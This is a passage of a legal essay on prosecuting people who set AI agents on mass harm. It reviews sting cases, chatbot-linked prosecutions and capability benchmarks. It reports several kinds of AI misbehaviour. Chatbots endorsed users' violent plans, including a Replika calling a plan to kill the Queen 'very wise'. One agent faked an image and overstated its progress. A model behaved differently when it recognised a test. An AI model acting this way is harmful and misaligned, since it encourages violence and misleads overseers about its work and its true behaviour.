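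At sentencing, the defendants said they could never have carried out the attacks. In response, the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum and Response to Defendants' Objections* (2009) cited an earlier ruling that the extra punishment for terrorism depends on a defendant's purpose, not his ability. Prosecutors asked for the maximum, which was seventy years for Batiste, but he got thirteen and a half. The other four got between six and about nine and a half years, according to ICE's *Liberty City defendants sentenced to federal prison on terror-related charges* (2009). The hopelessness of the plot may have helped them, but the judge's remarks, as ABC7 Chicago reported them, mainly concerned the four followers' youth and Batiste's influence over them.

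Batiste's defence was similar to the joker's. He testified that he had only pretended to be a terrorist, hoping to swindle the informant out of $50,000 for his business. The third jury did not believe him, although the two hung juries suggest that some jurors had doubts about the case.

In 2006, a London jury acquitted three men who had tried to buy “red mercury”, a nonexistent substance that swindlers have long offered as an ingredient for nuclear weapons. The Register's *Amazing terror weapons* (2006) cited a statement by the International Atomic Energy Agency that there is no such substance. Mazher Mahmood, an undercover reporter for the *News of the World*, had posed as a possible supplier while keeping in close touch with the police.

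The Birmingham Post reported that the men faced two charges of conspiring to arrange funding or property for terrorism and one of having "a highly dangerous mercury based substance" for terrorism. The prosecutor told the jury that whether red mercury exists "is irrelevant". The Register thought the trial ludicrous but accepted that the prosecutor was right about the law, because the charges depended on what the men believed and intended.

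LCCSA's *Three cleared of plotting dirty bomb* (2006), a newspaper report reposted by an association of London lawyers, describes defences based on what the men knew and wanted. One said he thought the chemical was for cleaning banknotes. Another said he knew of no terror plot and hoped to clear his debts, and the third claimed he was going to tip off the police. The defence also called Mahmood a liar. English juries don't give reasons, so nobody can say which argument worked, and the verdict doesn't show that the jury refused to convict because the weapon was imaginary. The doubts about red mercury may have helped indirectly, since a buyer who has little idea what a substance is may also have little idea what it is for.

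### Weapons that failed without police help

On 21 July 2005, four men tried to set off home-made bombs on London underground trains and a bus. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *R -v- Asiedu* (2015) describes detonators made from household materials, with bolts, screws and washers packed around the main charges. The main charges did not explode, and nobody was injured. JURIST's *UK trial begins for accused July 21 London transit bombers* (2007) listed conspiracy to murder and attempted murder among the charges. The men said they had built the bombs to fail, as a hoax to protest against the Iraq war. The jury convicted all four of conspiracy to murder, and the judge gave them life sentences with a minimum of forty years.

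Their claim that the bombs were a hoax failed for much the same reason as Stone's claim to be a performance artist, because the bombs contained shrapnel, which a hoax would not need. But the bombs were the right kind of weapon and failed to work properly, so they are closer to the unloaded gun than to GPT-3.5.

The case of Kamel Bourgass, convicted in England in 2005 over a plot to spread ricin and other poisons, is a better match for the operator with the text-only agent. The main evidence was five pages of handwritten recipes. An expert witness who traced them to the internet wrote in The Irish Times' *Scare stories about terrorist threat blown away* that the work had made him feel “a great deal safer on the streets of London”. Bourgass also had castor beans, the raw material of ricin, but government scientists found no ricin in the flat. The jury could not agree on conspiracy to murder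 and convicted him of conspiring to cause a public nuisance, for which he got seventeen years. *Questions over ricin conspiracy* (Summers, 2005) reports that eight other men went free.

### What the convicted had done

Most of the people convicted had taken physical steps towards killing people. Mohamud wired a bomb and dialled the number. Crawford travelled to raise money and obtained a machine and a remote control, and the London bombers built their bombs and carried them onto trains. The Liberty City men had done the least, and it took three trials to convict five of them. These few cases fall under different laws, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it fits the importance American courts give to payment and preparation in ordinary attempt cases.

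An operator with a text-only agent has done none of these things. An operator whose agent acts in the world has at least supplied a payment card, which the agent has used to place orders. Both have pressed a key hoping it will lead to deaths, which resembles Mohamud's phone call except in its timing. Mohamud dialled after months of preparation, when the square was full of people and the bomb appeared ready, whereas the operator presses the key before there is a weapon, a target or a method.

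Undercover agents also arrange for suspects to do such things. Youssef and Hussein gave Mohamud errands to test his resolve, and every errand he completed became evidence. Nobody gives errands to a person alone with an AI agent, so an operator as determined as Mohamud may leave much weaker evidence.

### Entrapment

Critics of stings argue that the state manufactures the crimes it prosecutes. Before Youssef contacted Mohamud, the FBI's own case agent believed Mohamud had “left behind his radical thinking” and was a conflicted, easily manipulated kid. Mohamud's lawyers said he had neither the means nor the intent to commit terrorism until the FBI approached him. In the Liberty City case, the law professor M. Cherif Bassiouni mocked investigators for taking seriously a plan to poison restaurant salt shakers, and told ABC7 Chicago that experts would call the men “a bunch of jokers”.

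In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Crawford's lawyer, Reilly (2018), argued that Crawford had only talked about his idea until the government became involved. She wrote that after a congressman's office turned him away, he did not approach anyone else for two years. She added that he repeatedly told the agents he was finished with the project, and that they responded by urging him on.

American federal courts usually answer that the defendant was already *predisposed*, meaning ready to commit such a crime before the government approached him. The Ninth Circuit gives the most weight to whether the defendant showed any reluctance. Mohamud showed none, and at his first meeting with Youssef he proposed filling a car with explosives. The Second Circuit pointed out that Crawford had thought of the weapon himself and brought the agents a list of targets. It treated his doubts as occasional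 grumbling because he kept working on the plan until his arrest.

This answer is partly circular, because judges can infer what a defendant was like before he met the agents from what he later told them. Owens relied partly on such statements, although he also found enough evidence in articles Mohamud had written for a jihadi magazine.

Defendants can also argue that the government's conduct was so outrageous that the prosecution violates their constitutional rights. The Second Circuit said the argument normally requires coercion or a violation of the defendant's person, and it failed in all three American cases. Entrapment can still affect the sentence. Mohamud's trial judge thought the agents had “imperfectly” entrapped him with praise and religious talk, and gave him less than the life term the sentencing guidelines recommended. English law has no defence of entrapment, but since *R v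 Looseley* (2001) judges can halt a prosecution if the police created the crime.

None of these objections applies to an operator who acted alone. ChaosGPT's operator found the program, wrote the goals and turned off the approval setting himself, and nobody talked him into it. If such a person truly wanted people to die, convicting him would be fairer in this respect than convicting Mohamud.

### Belief in the weapon

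The case against Mohamud is stronger in another respect. He had good reason to think his bomb would work, because he had seen what he believed was a similar one explode. The plan he was convicted for would have killed many people in the square if Hussein had been a real bomb-maker. By contrast, nobody had sabotaged GPT-3.5, and its operator could have discovered its limits by watching it for half an hour.

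Crawford is somewhere between the two. The weapon he invented sounds fanciful, but a strong enough x-ray source can kill. The red mercury buyers are closer to the operator, because no supplier, however honest, could have sold them what they wanted. But their acquittals don't settle the point, since the jury may have believed their explanations.

Police could run a sting by advertising an AI agent without safeguards, supplying a program that only simulates actions, and arresting a customer who tells it to kill. That customer would have about as much reason as Mohamud did to believe his weapon worked, so the American precedents would apply to him much more directly than to ChaosGPT's operator. He could also argue entrapment.

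### People who never reached court

Published rulings cover only cases that prosecutors chose to bring. In November 2009, before Youssef appeared, an FBI contractor calling himself Bill Smith began emailing Mohamud and asked how to help "the fight". Mohamud told him to move somewhere with more Muslims and to watch out for spies, but never openly encouraged violence. The emails had stopped by May 2010. If the FBI had stopped then too, Mohamud would probably not appear in any court record, and there is no count of the suspects it stopped pursuing at that stage.

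A trial also cannot establish what the defendant would have done without the informant. According to the Associated Press, prosecutors believed that only the FBI had prevented Mohamud from committing terrorism, at home or abroad. When the agents asked him what he would have done if he had never met them, he said he had planned to leave the country and “find the right people”. He was a teenager, and he may have meant it or may have been trying to impress two men he admired. Prosecutors would face the same uncertainty if they argued that an operator whose AI agent had failed would go on to find a better weapon. They could point to Crawford, who said he had spent years hunting for parts, but they would have no figures for the people who gave up.

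## Court records of people charged after conversations with AI systems

A person who talks only to an AI system has no undercover agent giving him tasks, but he usually leaves a transcript. Prosecutors have used such transcripts mostly to support charges of making threats, stalking or possessing explosives. A few people have been charged with attempt, but those charges depended on physical bombs or chemicals. None of the prosecutions below is based on an attempt committed through an AI agent.

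### Threats typed to a chatbot

Darren Shida Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst, used ChatGPT to discuss plans to rape and kill his ex-girlfriend. According to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* (2026), OpenAI considered the messages a serious threat and reported them to the FBI. Zhou pleaded guilty in a Florida court to aggravated stalking, threatening in writing to kill or injure someone, and unlawfully using a communications device. The judge gave him eight years of probation and withheld adjudication, which in Florida means he was not formally convicted despite his guilty plea.

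None of these offences required proof that Zhou had begun to kill anyone. Aggravated stalking depends on how the accused treated a particular victim, and the communications offence covers using a device to further another serious crime. The written-threats statute is of most interest to AI operators because it applies to a threat sent in any way that lets another person view it. Other users can't see a private ChatGPT conversation, but OpenAI's staff sometimes can. If the charge rested on those messages alone, a trial court might have had to decide whether it was enough that someone at the company could have read them. Zhou's guilty plea made that decision unnecessary.

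In Sydney, police arrested David Lan Thackray, 29, on 18 October 2026 over messages to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* (Singh, 2026) reports that he allegedly told Claude he would shoot several children at a childcare centre near his home. He also allegedly mentioned one of the men accused of the Bondi Beach shooting, in which 15 people died in December 2025. Prosecutors opposed Thackray's release, telling the court that he intended to “start murdering people in Sydney”. His lawyer said there was “no weight behind” the words and called them a stress-induced outburst after Thackray had tried to use the chatbot to treat an ear infection. The court kept Thackray in custody for a mental health assessment. These are allegations, and he has no criminal record.

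The charge was much milder than the prosecutors' language. Police accused Thackray of using a carriage service, meaning a phone or internet connection, "to menace, harass or offend". The maximum sentence is five years. The prosecution has to prove that reasonable people would regard the use as menacing, harassing or offensive, but not that he intended to kill.

Australia also makes it an offence to use a phone or internet connection to threaten to kill someone, with a maximum sentence of ten years. The threat must be made to “another person”, and the accused must intend that person to fear that he will carry it out. Claude is not a person, and Thackray could hardly have meant to frighten it. The offence therefore excludes threats made only to a chatbot, just as conspiracy and solicitation exclude a lone operator, because each requires a second person. The lesser charge does not mention a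 second person, but a court may still doubt whether a message can menace anybody if no human was meant to read it.

Some defendants had also threatened people directly. AllSides' *ChatGPT hyped up violent stalker who believed he was "God's assassin"* (2025) summarised the American case against Brett Michael Dadig, whom prosecutors accused of stalking more than ten women at boutique gyms. ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged him. He faced up to seventy years in prison on charges of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and making interstate threats, all of which prosecutors could have brought even if he had never used a chatbot.

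A stalking charge against ChaosGPT's operator would be hopeless because there was no particular victim. A threat charge would be only slightly better, because "destroy humanity" threatens everyone but frightens almost nobody. American free-speech law restricts such charges further. Threat offences also produce an odd ranking of the five operators. Because these offences exist mainly to protect people from fear, the operator who publishes his agent's messages as a joke runs a greater legal risk than the one who is serious but keeps his folder of murder plans private.

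### Explosives, weapons and attempts

Ben Banham, a 38-year-old supermarket manager from Essex, made a bomb. When police raided his flat on 10 March 2026, they found a black cylinder with a fuse and several containers of gunpowder, and evacuated 80 properties. Talker, a news service, reported from his trial that September. Banham was a “prepper”, someone who stockpiles supplies for a disaster, and had named his chatbot Prometheus. ChatGPT told him he had “the right mindset” and was not paranoid.

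He admitted possessing the device but denied the charge of possessing explosives with intent to endanger life or cause serious damage. This is a preparation offence under the Explosive Substances Act 1883, so the prosecution does not have to show that anything exploded. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The main dispute was over what he meant to do with the bomb. His diary for July 2025 described a plan to make gunpowder to defend the family home, and then a device that could injure or kill as “a last resort”. A prosecutor could read this as an intention to hurt people if he thought it necessary, while his lawyers could answer that he was preparing for a collapse of society that might never happen.

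An earlier English case came closer to a killing. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. When he told Sarai his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied that this was "very wise".

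Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, making threats to kill and possessing an offensive weapon, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years. The Treason Act covers having a weapon near the monarch with intent to injure or alarm her, so prosecutors did not need to prove attempted murder. They might have struggled to prove it under the reasoning in *Geddes*, because he was still some way from the Queen. Since attempted murder is doubtful in England even for a man inside the castle grounds with a loaded crossbow, a man at home using GPT-3.5 is not close to committing it.

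American prosecutors charged Michael Gann, a 55-year-old from Long Island, with attempted destruction of property with explosives, among other counts. NBC News' *Helped by AI, man built bombs he planned to detonate in Manhattan* (2025) reported that a federal indictment accused him of building seven bombs with AI's help, which he called “easier than buying gun powder”. Gann's case shows that a plan developed with AI can lead to an attempt charge, but the AI system provided only instructions. The substantial step was making and placing the bombs, which Gann had allegedly done himself.

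The case with the motive closest to ChaosGPT's goal is the May 2025 car bombing outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed the bomber, Guy Bartkus, and injured four people. Investigators said Bartkus believed that people should not be born without their consent, and that records from an AI chat application showed him researching powerful explosions. Prosecutors charged his associate Daniel Park with providing and attempting to provide material support to terrorists. The charges rested on allegations that Park had shipped Bartkus large quantities of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser used in bombs. Park died in custody a few weeks later, before the case could go to trial.

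Software output can be enough for a conviction if the law bans creating it. In 2024, a Tokyo court gave Ryuki Hayashi a suspended prison sentence for using generative AI to create ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Making such a program is an offence in Japan. Hayashi wanted money and was not trying to kill anyone, but his case is relevant to people who sincerely direct a text-only agent toward mass harm. If the agent produces working malware, a prosecutor in a country with such an offence may not need to argue attempted murder. The offence would not cover someone whose agent produced only bad plans for ending humanity.

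### Why prosecutors choose these charges

The choice of charge depends partly on when police learn of a worrying conversation, which can be before the user has bought anything or gone anywhere. People could die if police wait for better evidence of an attempt, so they may arrest the user early and charge an offence that the existing evidence supports. Thackray's prosecutors could tell a court that they feared a massacre while relying on an offence that requires no preparation for one.

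Threat and possession charges are also easier to prove than attempted murder, because a jury can read a message or look at a bomb. In *Molasky*, the Missouri case, the attempt charge failed because the murder plans never went beyond talk. If the lesser offences allow a long sentence, as in Dadig's case, a prosecutor gains little by adding a weak attempt charge.

These incentives make the record poor evidence of what the law allows. A prosecutor's decision to charge stalking does not show that a court would have rejected a charge of attempted murder. Guilty pleas are even weaker evidence, because the two sides may have bargained over the charges before a judge examined the difficult ones.

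### Twelve plots in Europe and North America

In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*. The study identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI since the beginning of 2025. It analysed twelve violent plots in which chatbots had supported the planners. It covered only operational uses in Europe and North America, leaving out the far more common use of AI for propaganda.

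The study opens with a teenager arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with AI's help. Court records and press reports from other cases give a better idea of what such help involves. Fortune (2025) reported that Matthew Livelsberger, the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. These were requests for information, and Livelsberger carried out the attack himself.

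Livelsberger's attack and the Palm Springs bombing both happened within the period and region ICCT studied, so at least some AI-assisted plots there have gone beyond planning. These plots differ from the operator's case because they did not require an AI system capable of killing. Livelsberger had a truck and explosives, and a chatbot that could only answer questions was still useful to him. An agent that could never carry out an attack may likewise help a person who can. If the earnest operator reads the folder of plans and starts following one, the agent's weakness is no longer a good measure of the danger.

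The geographical limit excludes at least one large case. In India, investigators filed a 7,500-page chargesheet over a November 2025 car bombing near Delhi's Red Fort. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) put the death toll at 11 and described one of the accused, Jasir Bilal Wani, as the “in-house engineer” of an al-Qaeda offshoot. He allegedly asked ChatGPT for explosive mixtures and ways to build rocket bombs, and tested some in forests. ICCT also cites a Cambridge University project in which Boko Haram militants in West Africa described using chatbots to improve their explosives and tactics, and said they “use it a lot”. Few of those users are likely to appear in European or American court records.

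### How conversations reach the police

Sometimes the AI company reports the user, which is how Zhou's case began. In Thackray's case, police said that Interpol had flagged the conversations. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it sends conversations about harming others to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may contact the police. Singh mentioned that Anthropic may also share user data with the authorities in certain emergencies. American law allows communications providers to hand over messages without a warrant when they believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury.

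Police can also get a warrant for the company's records, or find the messages on a phone or laptop after an arrest. Messages found after an attack can help explain it, but they come too late to help prevent it. Las Vegas police were still searching Livelsberger's laptop and phone when they announced, nearly a week after his death, that he had used ChatGPT.

In February 2026, an attacker in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge killed several people, including students and members of the attacker's own family. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June and considered contacting the police, but did not because it decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) describes the resulting argument about whether a company should report threats or protect its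 users' confidentiality. After the attack, OpenAI said it had loosened its criteria for reporting, which no longer require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of the violence.

A requirement of imminent harm works much like a danger-based rule, except that a company's employees apply it before any prosecutor sees the case. ChaosGPT's five goals would probably not have met it, since they named no target, date or workable method. Looser criteria might catch operators who sincerely want to cause harm, but companies would also report more jokes and safety tests to the police. Companies are under pressure to report more. In December 2026, a coalition of state and local prosecutors urged AI companies to expand their safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

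Company reporting also depends on where the model runs. GPT-3.5 ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could in principle have examined ChaosGPT's requests. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one released for anyone to run, can give it the same goal on a private machine without any company seeing the prompt. This difference affects the chance of detection, which is important for deterrence, and probably favours operators with some technical skill.

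### Chat logs as proof of intent

Thackray's prosecutors told the court that they understood “what's in his mind” from his interactions with Claude. Conversations with chatbots are often more candid than messages to other people, and they include dates and the context of an alarming sentence. They also have little legal protection. IBTimes UK's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Are Increasingly Turning Up as Evidence* (2026) warned users that these conversations lack legal privilege, the rule that keeps a client's discussions with a lawyer out of court. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his own case were not privileged.

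However, a user may write to a chatbot partly to create evidence. Jonathan Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarette starts a fire. Investigators alleged that he was trying to create a record of an innocent explanation for a fire he had started in the hills above Los Angeles. That fire later became the Palisades fire. IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* (2026) reported his conviction in November 2026, after an earlier jury had split ten to two. Investigators could similarly suspect an AI operator who types “this is only a test” just before starting an agent.

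Fiction is also hard to interpret as evidence of intent. IBTimes UK's *Massachusetts Teen Arjun Aravind Used ChatGPT to Script Chilling Gothic Murder Stories* (2026) reports that Massachusetts prosecutors have charged a teenager with murdering his family and allege that he used ChatGPT to create dark fantasies. Violent stories alone would be weak evidence that their writer meant to kill, because plenty of people write them, even if they look like a warning after a killing.

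An agent's log is weaker evidence of what the user was thinking than a conversation is. Jurors could follow how Banham's ideas developed through the many messages he typed, whereas ChaosGPT's operator typed only a few lines and the software generated almost everything else. Shane Collery, the judge in Banham's trial, told jurors that the chatbot's messages were included to show what Banham was being told, and warned them not to believe its statements about the law. A jury in an agent case would need a stronger warning, because the software would probably have written the most violent sentences in the log.

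Those sentences could still matter if the operator read them. Suppose the agent proposes buying poison, stops for approval, and the operator approves. His approval is evidence of what he wanted, and how long he took to give it may show whether he read the proposal. In continuous mode he approves nothing after the start, which gives prosecutors their best argument that he had done his last act but leaves them with less evidence of his intent.

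### Cases missing from the records

Livelsberger, Bartkus and the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who were among the most dangerous users, all died before they could be tried, so no court had to decide what their conversations proved. Counting only prosecutions therefore understates how often AI-assisted plans end in violence.

Other omissions make users look more dangerous than they are. Companies report the conversations that frighten their reviewers, prosecutors choose the strongest of those cases, and journalists are more likely to mention a chatbot when the crime is shocking. The ICCT study starts from known plots, so it cannot show how many people discussed violence with a chatbot and then lost interest. To estimate how often such people later hurt anyone, researchers would need the companies' data on users they reviewed but did not report.

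## Capability tests and what counts as an incapable agent

An agent's log may be good evidence of what its operator wanted, but it often shows little about what the agent could have done, because it may end at the first obstacle. If a model refuses in its first reply, nobody can tell from the log whether it had the skill to go further. A court applying a danger-based rule would need to know this, and so would an English judge choosing a sentence.

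### Four reasons for failure

An agent with a harmful goal can fail because it lacks the skill, because it lacks tools or access, because it refuses, or because somebody stops it.

ChaosGPT failed mainly because it lacked skill, and this is the reason for failure that looks most like inherent impossibility, as when someone tries to sink a battleship with a pop-gun. A defence lawyer in Italy or Austria would therefore want to show that the agent would have failed even with better tools and no one stopping it.

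Missing tools are harder to classify. If the agent has a payment card and the bank declines it, the failure resembles pulling the trigger of a policeman's pistol that happens to be empty. If the operator never gave the agent any way to act outside the computer, as in the third case, the plan itself lacked the necessary tools, and replacing GPT-3.5 with the best model of 2026 would not supply them. The folder would contain better plans, and a person who followed them could do more harm, but the agent still could not carry them out. Progress in AI therefore changes the fourth case much more than the third.

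A refusal looks more like ordinary bad luck than incapability. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can buy, has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for approved organisations. If Fable refuses a request that Mythos would answer, the model is capable, and the operator is like a burglar who finds the window locked. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so a prompt that fails today might work tomorrow. That would matter to a Japanese court asking whether other circumstances could have led to a death.

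Some safeguards switch models instead of blocking the answer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity queries to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Opus 5, both less capable than Fable. An operator who paid for Fable may therefore have had a weaker agent than he thought at the steps that mattered. The agent would then be limited by a lack of skill rather than by a refusal, and a court would have to find out which model answered.

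The operator's excuse is weakest when the agent is interrupted. If the police seize his computer, the plan fails for reasons unrelated to the agent's quality, and courts regularly convict would-be killers whom the police caught in time. But after the seizure no one can observe what the agent would have done next, so a danger-based rule would still require evidence about that.

An agent is incapable only if it lacks the skill or the tools to do the harm. One that refuses, or that the police switch off, may have been able to do it. An agent can also fail for more than one reason. ChaosGPT's second agent refused to help, but it too ran on GPT-3.5 and would have failed even if it had agreed.

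### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest measures of what agents can do, though it does not test criminal tasks. It collected 240 projects, such as floor plans, animated videos and web games, mostly from freelancers who had sold the work to clients. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files. Three people then compared its work with the professional's, and the agent passed if most of them thought a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. Some failures were basic, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

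The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score by the middle of 2026 was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. In November Anthropic listed Fable 5.2 at 41.3%. Fable 5.1, about two months older, had scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 20.8%. GPT-3.5 would presumably have scored close to zero, since it was more than two years older than the models that scored only about 2%.

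Better models explain only part of the improvement. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project, supplied a computer with more than thirty professional programs, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. An operator who runs the same model with only a web browser and a few dollars of credit has a much weaker agent.

The rise matters a great deal for plans with many steps. Suppose a plan consists of five jobs as hard as these projects, all of which must succeed, and the agent gets one try at each. At a success rate of 2.5% per job, the chance of finishing the plan is 0.025⁵, or about one in a hundred million. At 41.3%, it is 0.413⁵, or about one in eighty. Real steps are not independent and an agent can often try again, so neither figure estimates how an actual agent would perform. But the difference between them shows why the label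 "incapable" is harder to apply now than it was in 2023.

However, the index leaves out most of what makes an attack difficult. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, teamwork and projects that require talking to the client. The agents also did not have to hide what they were doing, and nobody tried to stop them. But the index may also understate the danger, because poor quality was the most common fault in the 2025 results, and an attack does not need to look professional to kill people.

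A court could not safely infer a model's ability at one task from its ability at another. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed at projects that take people longer. Models finished some coding and digital art in minutes but could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. High scores do not make a model a competent employee. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, none met the standard it expects of its staff.

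### Biological and cyber misuse

Anthropic uses two thresholds for how much a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) placed Mythos 5.1 above the lower threshold, meaning the model could significantly help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not reach the higher threshold, which is being able to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

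Two months later, Anthropic reported on an exercise with Mythos 5.2 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Each of the 32 participants worked on a scenario about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare earths, and 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a team of experts wrote the best one. Anthropic found “subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment” in the model and again placed it below the higher threshold.

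This exercise measured how much a model helps people who are already working on a problem, and those people produced reports. An agent working alone would have to supply the judgment that the model lacked. The results are therefore more worrying when the operator knows some biology and reads the plans than when the operator starts the agent and leaves it unsupervised.

Cyberattacks suit an agent better because it can carry out many of the steps on a computer. In Anthropic's November table, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws. It scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, another cybersecurity test. Each laboratory uses its own tasks for CyScenarioBench, so rivals' scores are not strictly comparable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had warned in June that, without safeguards, people could misuse such abilities to cause serious damage. An attack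 on a hospital's computers could kill patients, but finding a flaw is only part of such an attack. A score for finding flaws doesn't measure how often an agent would get past people defending a live system, or how many deaths would follow.

In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that four widely used chatbots all produced feasible information that could help someone plan an attack.

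None of these assessments tested whether an agent could destroy humanity, and none of the results suggests that a publicly available one could. An agent given ChaosGPT's five goals today would almost certainly fail to destroy humanity, the first of them, but it might do serious damage while trying. An agent that can't do what its operator asked can therefore still be capable of a smaller mass killing.

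### Proving what an agent could do

A court would have to establish what one model could do on one date, with particular tools and settings. Published scores seldom cover those exact conditions. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, point out that laboratories often test different things and, even on the same benchmark, may use different versions, tools or settings. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported that Fable 5.2 did worse on one coding test at its maximum effort setting than at the level below, although the average cost per task had risen to $44.70.

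Safeguards can change while the model's name stays the same. In August 2026 Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic still blocked riskier work such as virology, but the model might have answered an innocent laboratory question in late August that it had refused in July. Refusals also distort test scores. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when a second model answered the questions it refused, but fell significantly when testers counted refusals as failures. An expert witness who quoted only the lower ranking would make the model's refusals look like a lack of ability.

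The obvious test is to run the agent again under supervision. This is practical with an open-weight model if somebody kept the operator's files. If a company controls the model, the expert needs its cooperation, and it may have withdrawn that version. In either case, the websites will have changed, and the strangers who received the agent's emails have already seen them, so their first reactions can't be reproduced. The expert also can't let a dangerous plan run to the end, and must test harmless substitutes for the worst steps.

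The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In 43% of the transcripts from one audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, Anthropic found strong signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a choice. Cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed. A refusal in the expert's laboratory is therefore weak evidence that the model would have refused the operator.

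Repeated failures cannot prove that success was impossible. If an agent fails in all of 100 independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of runs). A 3% chance of success would be a minor concern for shoplifting but a very serious one for a massacre. ChaosGPT was clearly incapable even without this calculation, because it had no way to get from a Google search to a weapon. A current agent with money and an email account is much harder to dismiss as incapable.

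An inconclusive capability test helps the operator in countries where the prosecution must prove that the conduct was dangerous, and helps the prosecution in countries where the operator must show that he and his conduct were harmless. A rule based on the operator's belief avoids most of this difficulty, because the agent's real ability is then only indirect evidence of what the operator thought.

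An agent's account of its progress is not reliable evidence of its ability. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tended to be too optimistic about their work, and that GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to have modelled in 3D. An automated judge also overrated GPT-5.5, passing 17.9% of its projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. An agent may therefore record in its log that it has found a willing supplier when no such supplier exists.

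Evidence of what an ordinary user would have believed must come from other sources, such as news reports, advertisements and companies' warnings. Anthropic tells customers that Fable 5.2 can run engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents, and that people could misuse it to "build dangerous bioweapons". A customer who concluded that it could kill a great many people would not show a gross lack of understanding. But Anthropic says on the same page that safeguards block or limit such uses, so the customer should also have expected the model to refuse.

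### Judging before and after the event

A court can assess an agent's capability as it appeared when the operator started it or as it appears at trial. Hindsight usually helps the defence, because an obstacle seems insurmountable once the agent has failed to get past it. If courts relied entirely on hindsight, they would acquit everyone charged with a failed attempt, because the failure itself would count as proof that the attempt could not have succeeded.

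Testing a model after the event can also help the prosecution. People often learn to get more out of an old model by giving it better tools or a second agent to check its work, so an expert in 2028 might make a 2026 model do something that nobody knew it could do in 2026. Convicting an operator on that evidence would be unfair if his own set-up had no such tools, because he would be answering for a danger he had not created.

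Judging only by what people believed beforehand is also a problem, because they may have been wrong. Anyone who relied on the automated judge's score for GPT-5.5 would have thought the model almost three times as capable as it was.

It is probably fairest to use different evidence to decide what the agent could have done and whether the operator's belief about it was reasonable. To show what the agent could have done on the day it ran, experts should be free to use tests from any date, as long as they test the operator's actual set-up and allow for runs that might have gone differently. Whether the operator's belief was reasonable depends on what the public could have known that day, so later tests are irrelevant to it. A judge might therefore have to let jurors hear about a later test but tell them to disregard it when they decide whether the operator's mistake was obvious.

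## Moral theory and experiments on public judgment

Even when capability tests show that an agent could never have killed anyone, they don't settle whether its operator deserves punishment. Philosophers of criminal law have long argued about hopeless attempts, mostly using examples of gunmen who miss. An operator who earnestly directs a text-only agent toward mass harm is a hard case for all of them, because he wants people dead and has acted on that wish but has produced only bad plans.

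### Luck and blame

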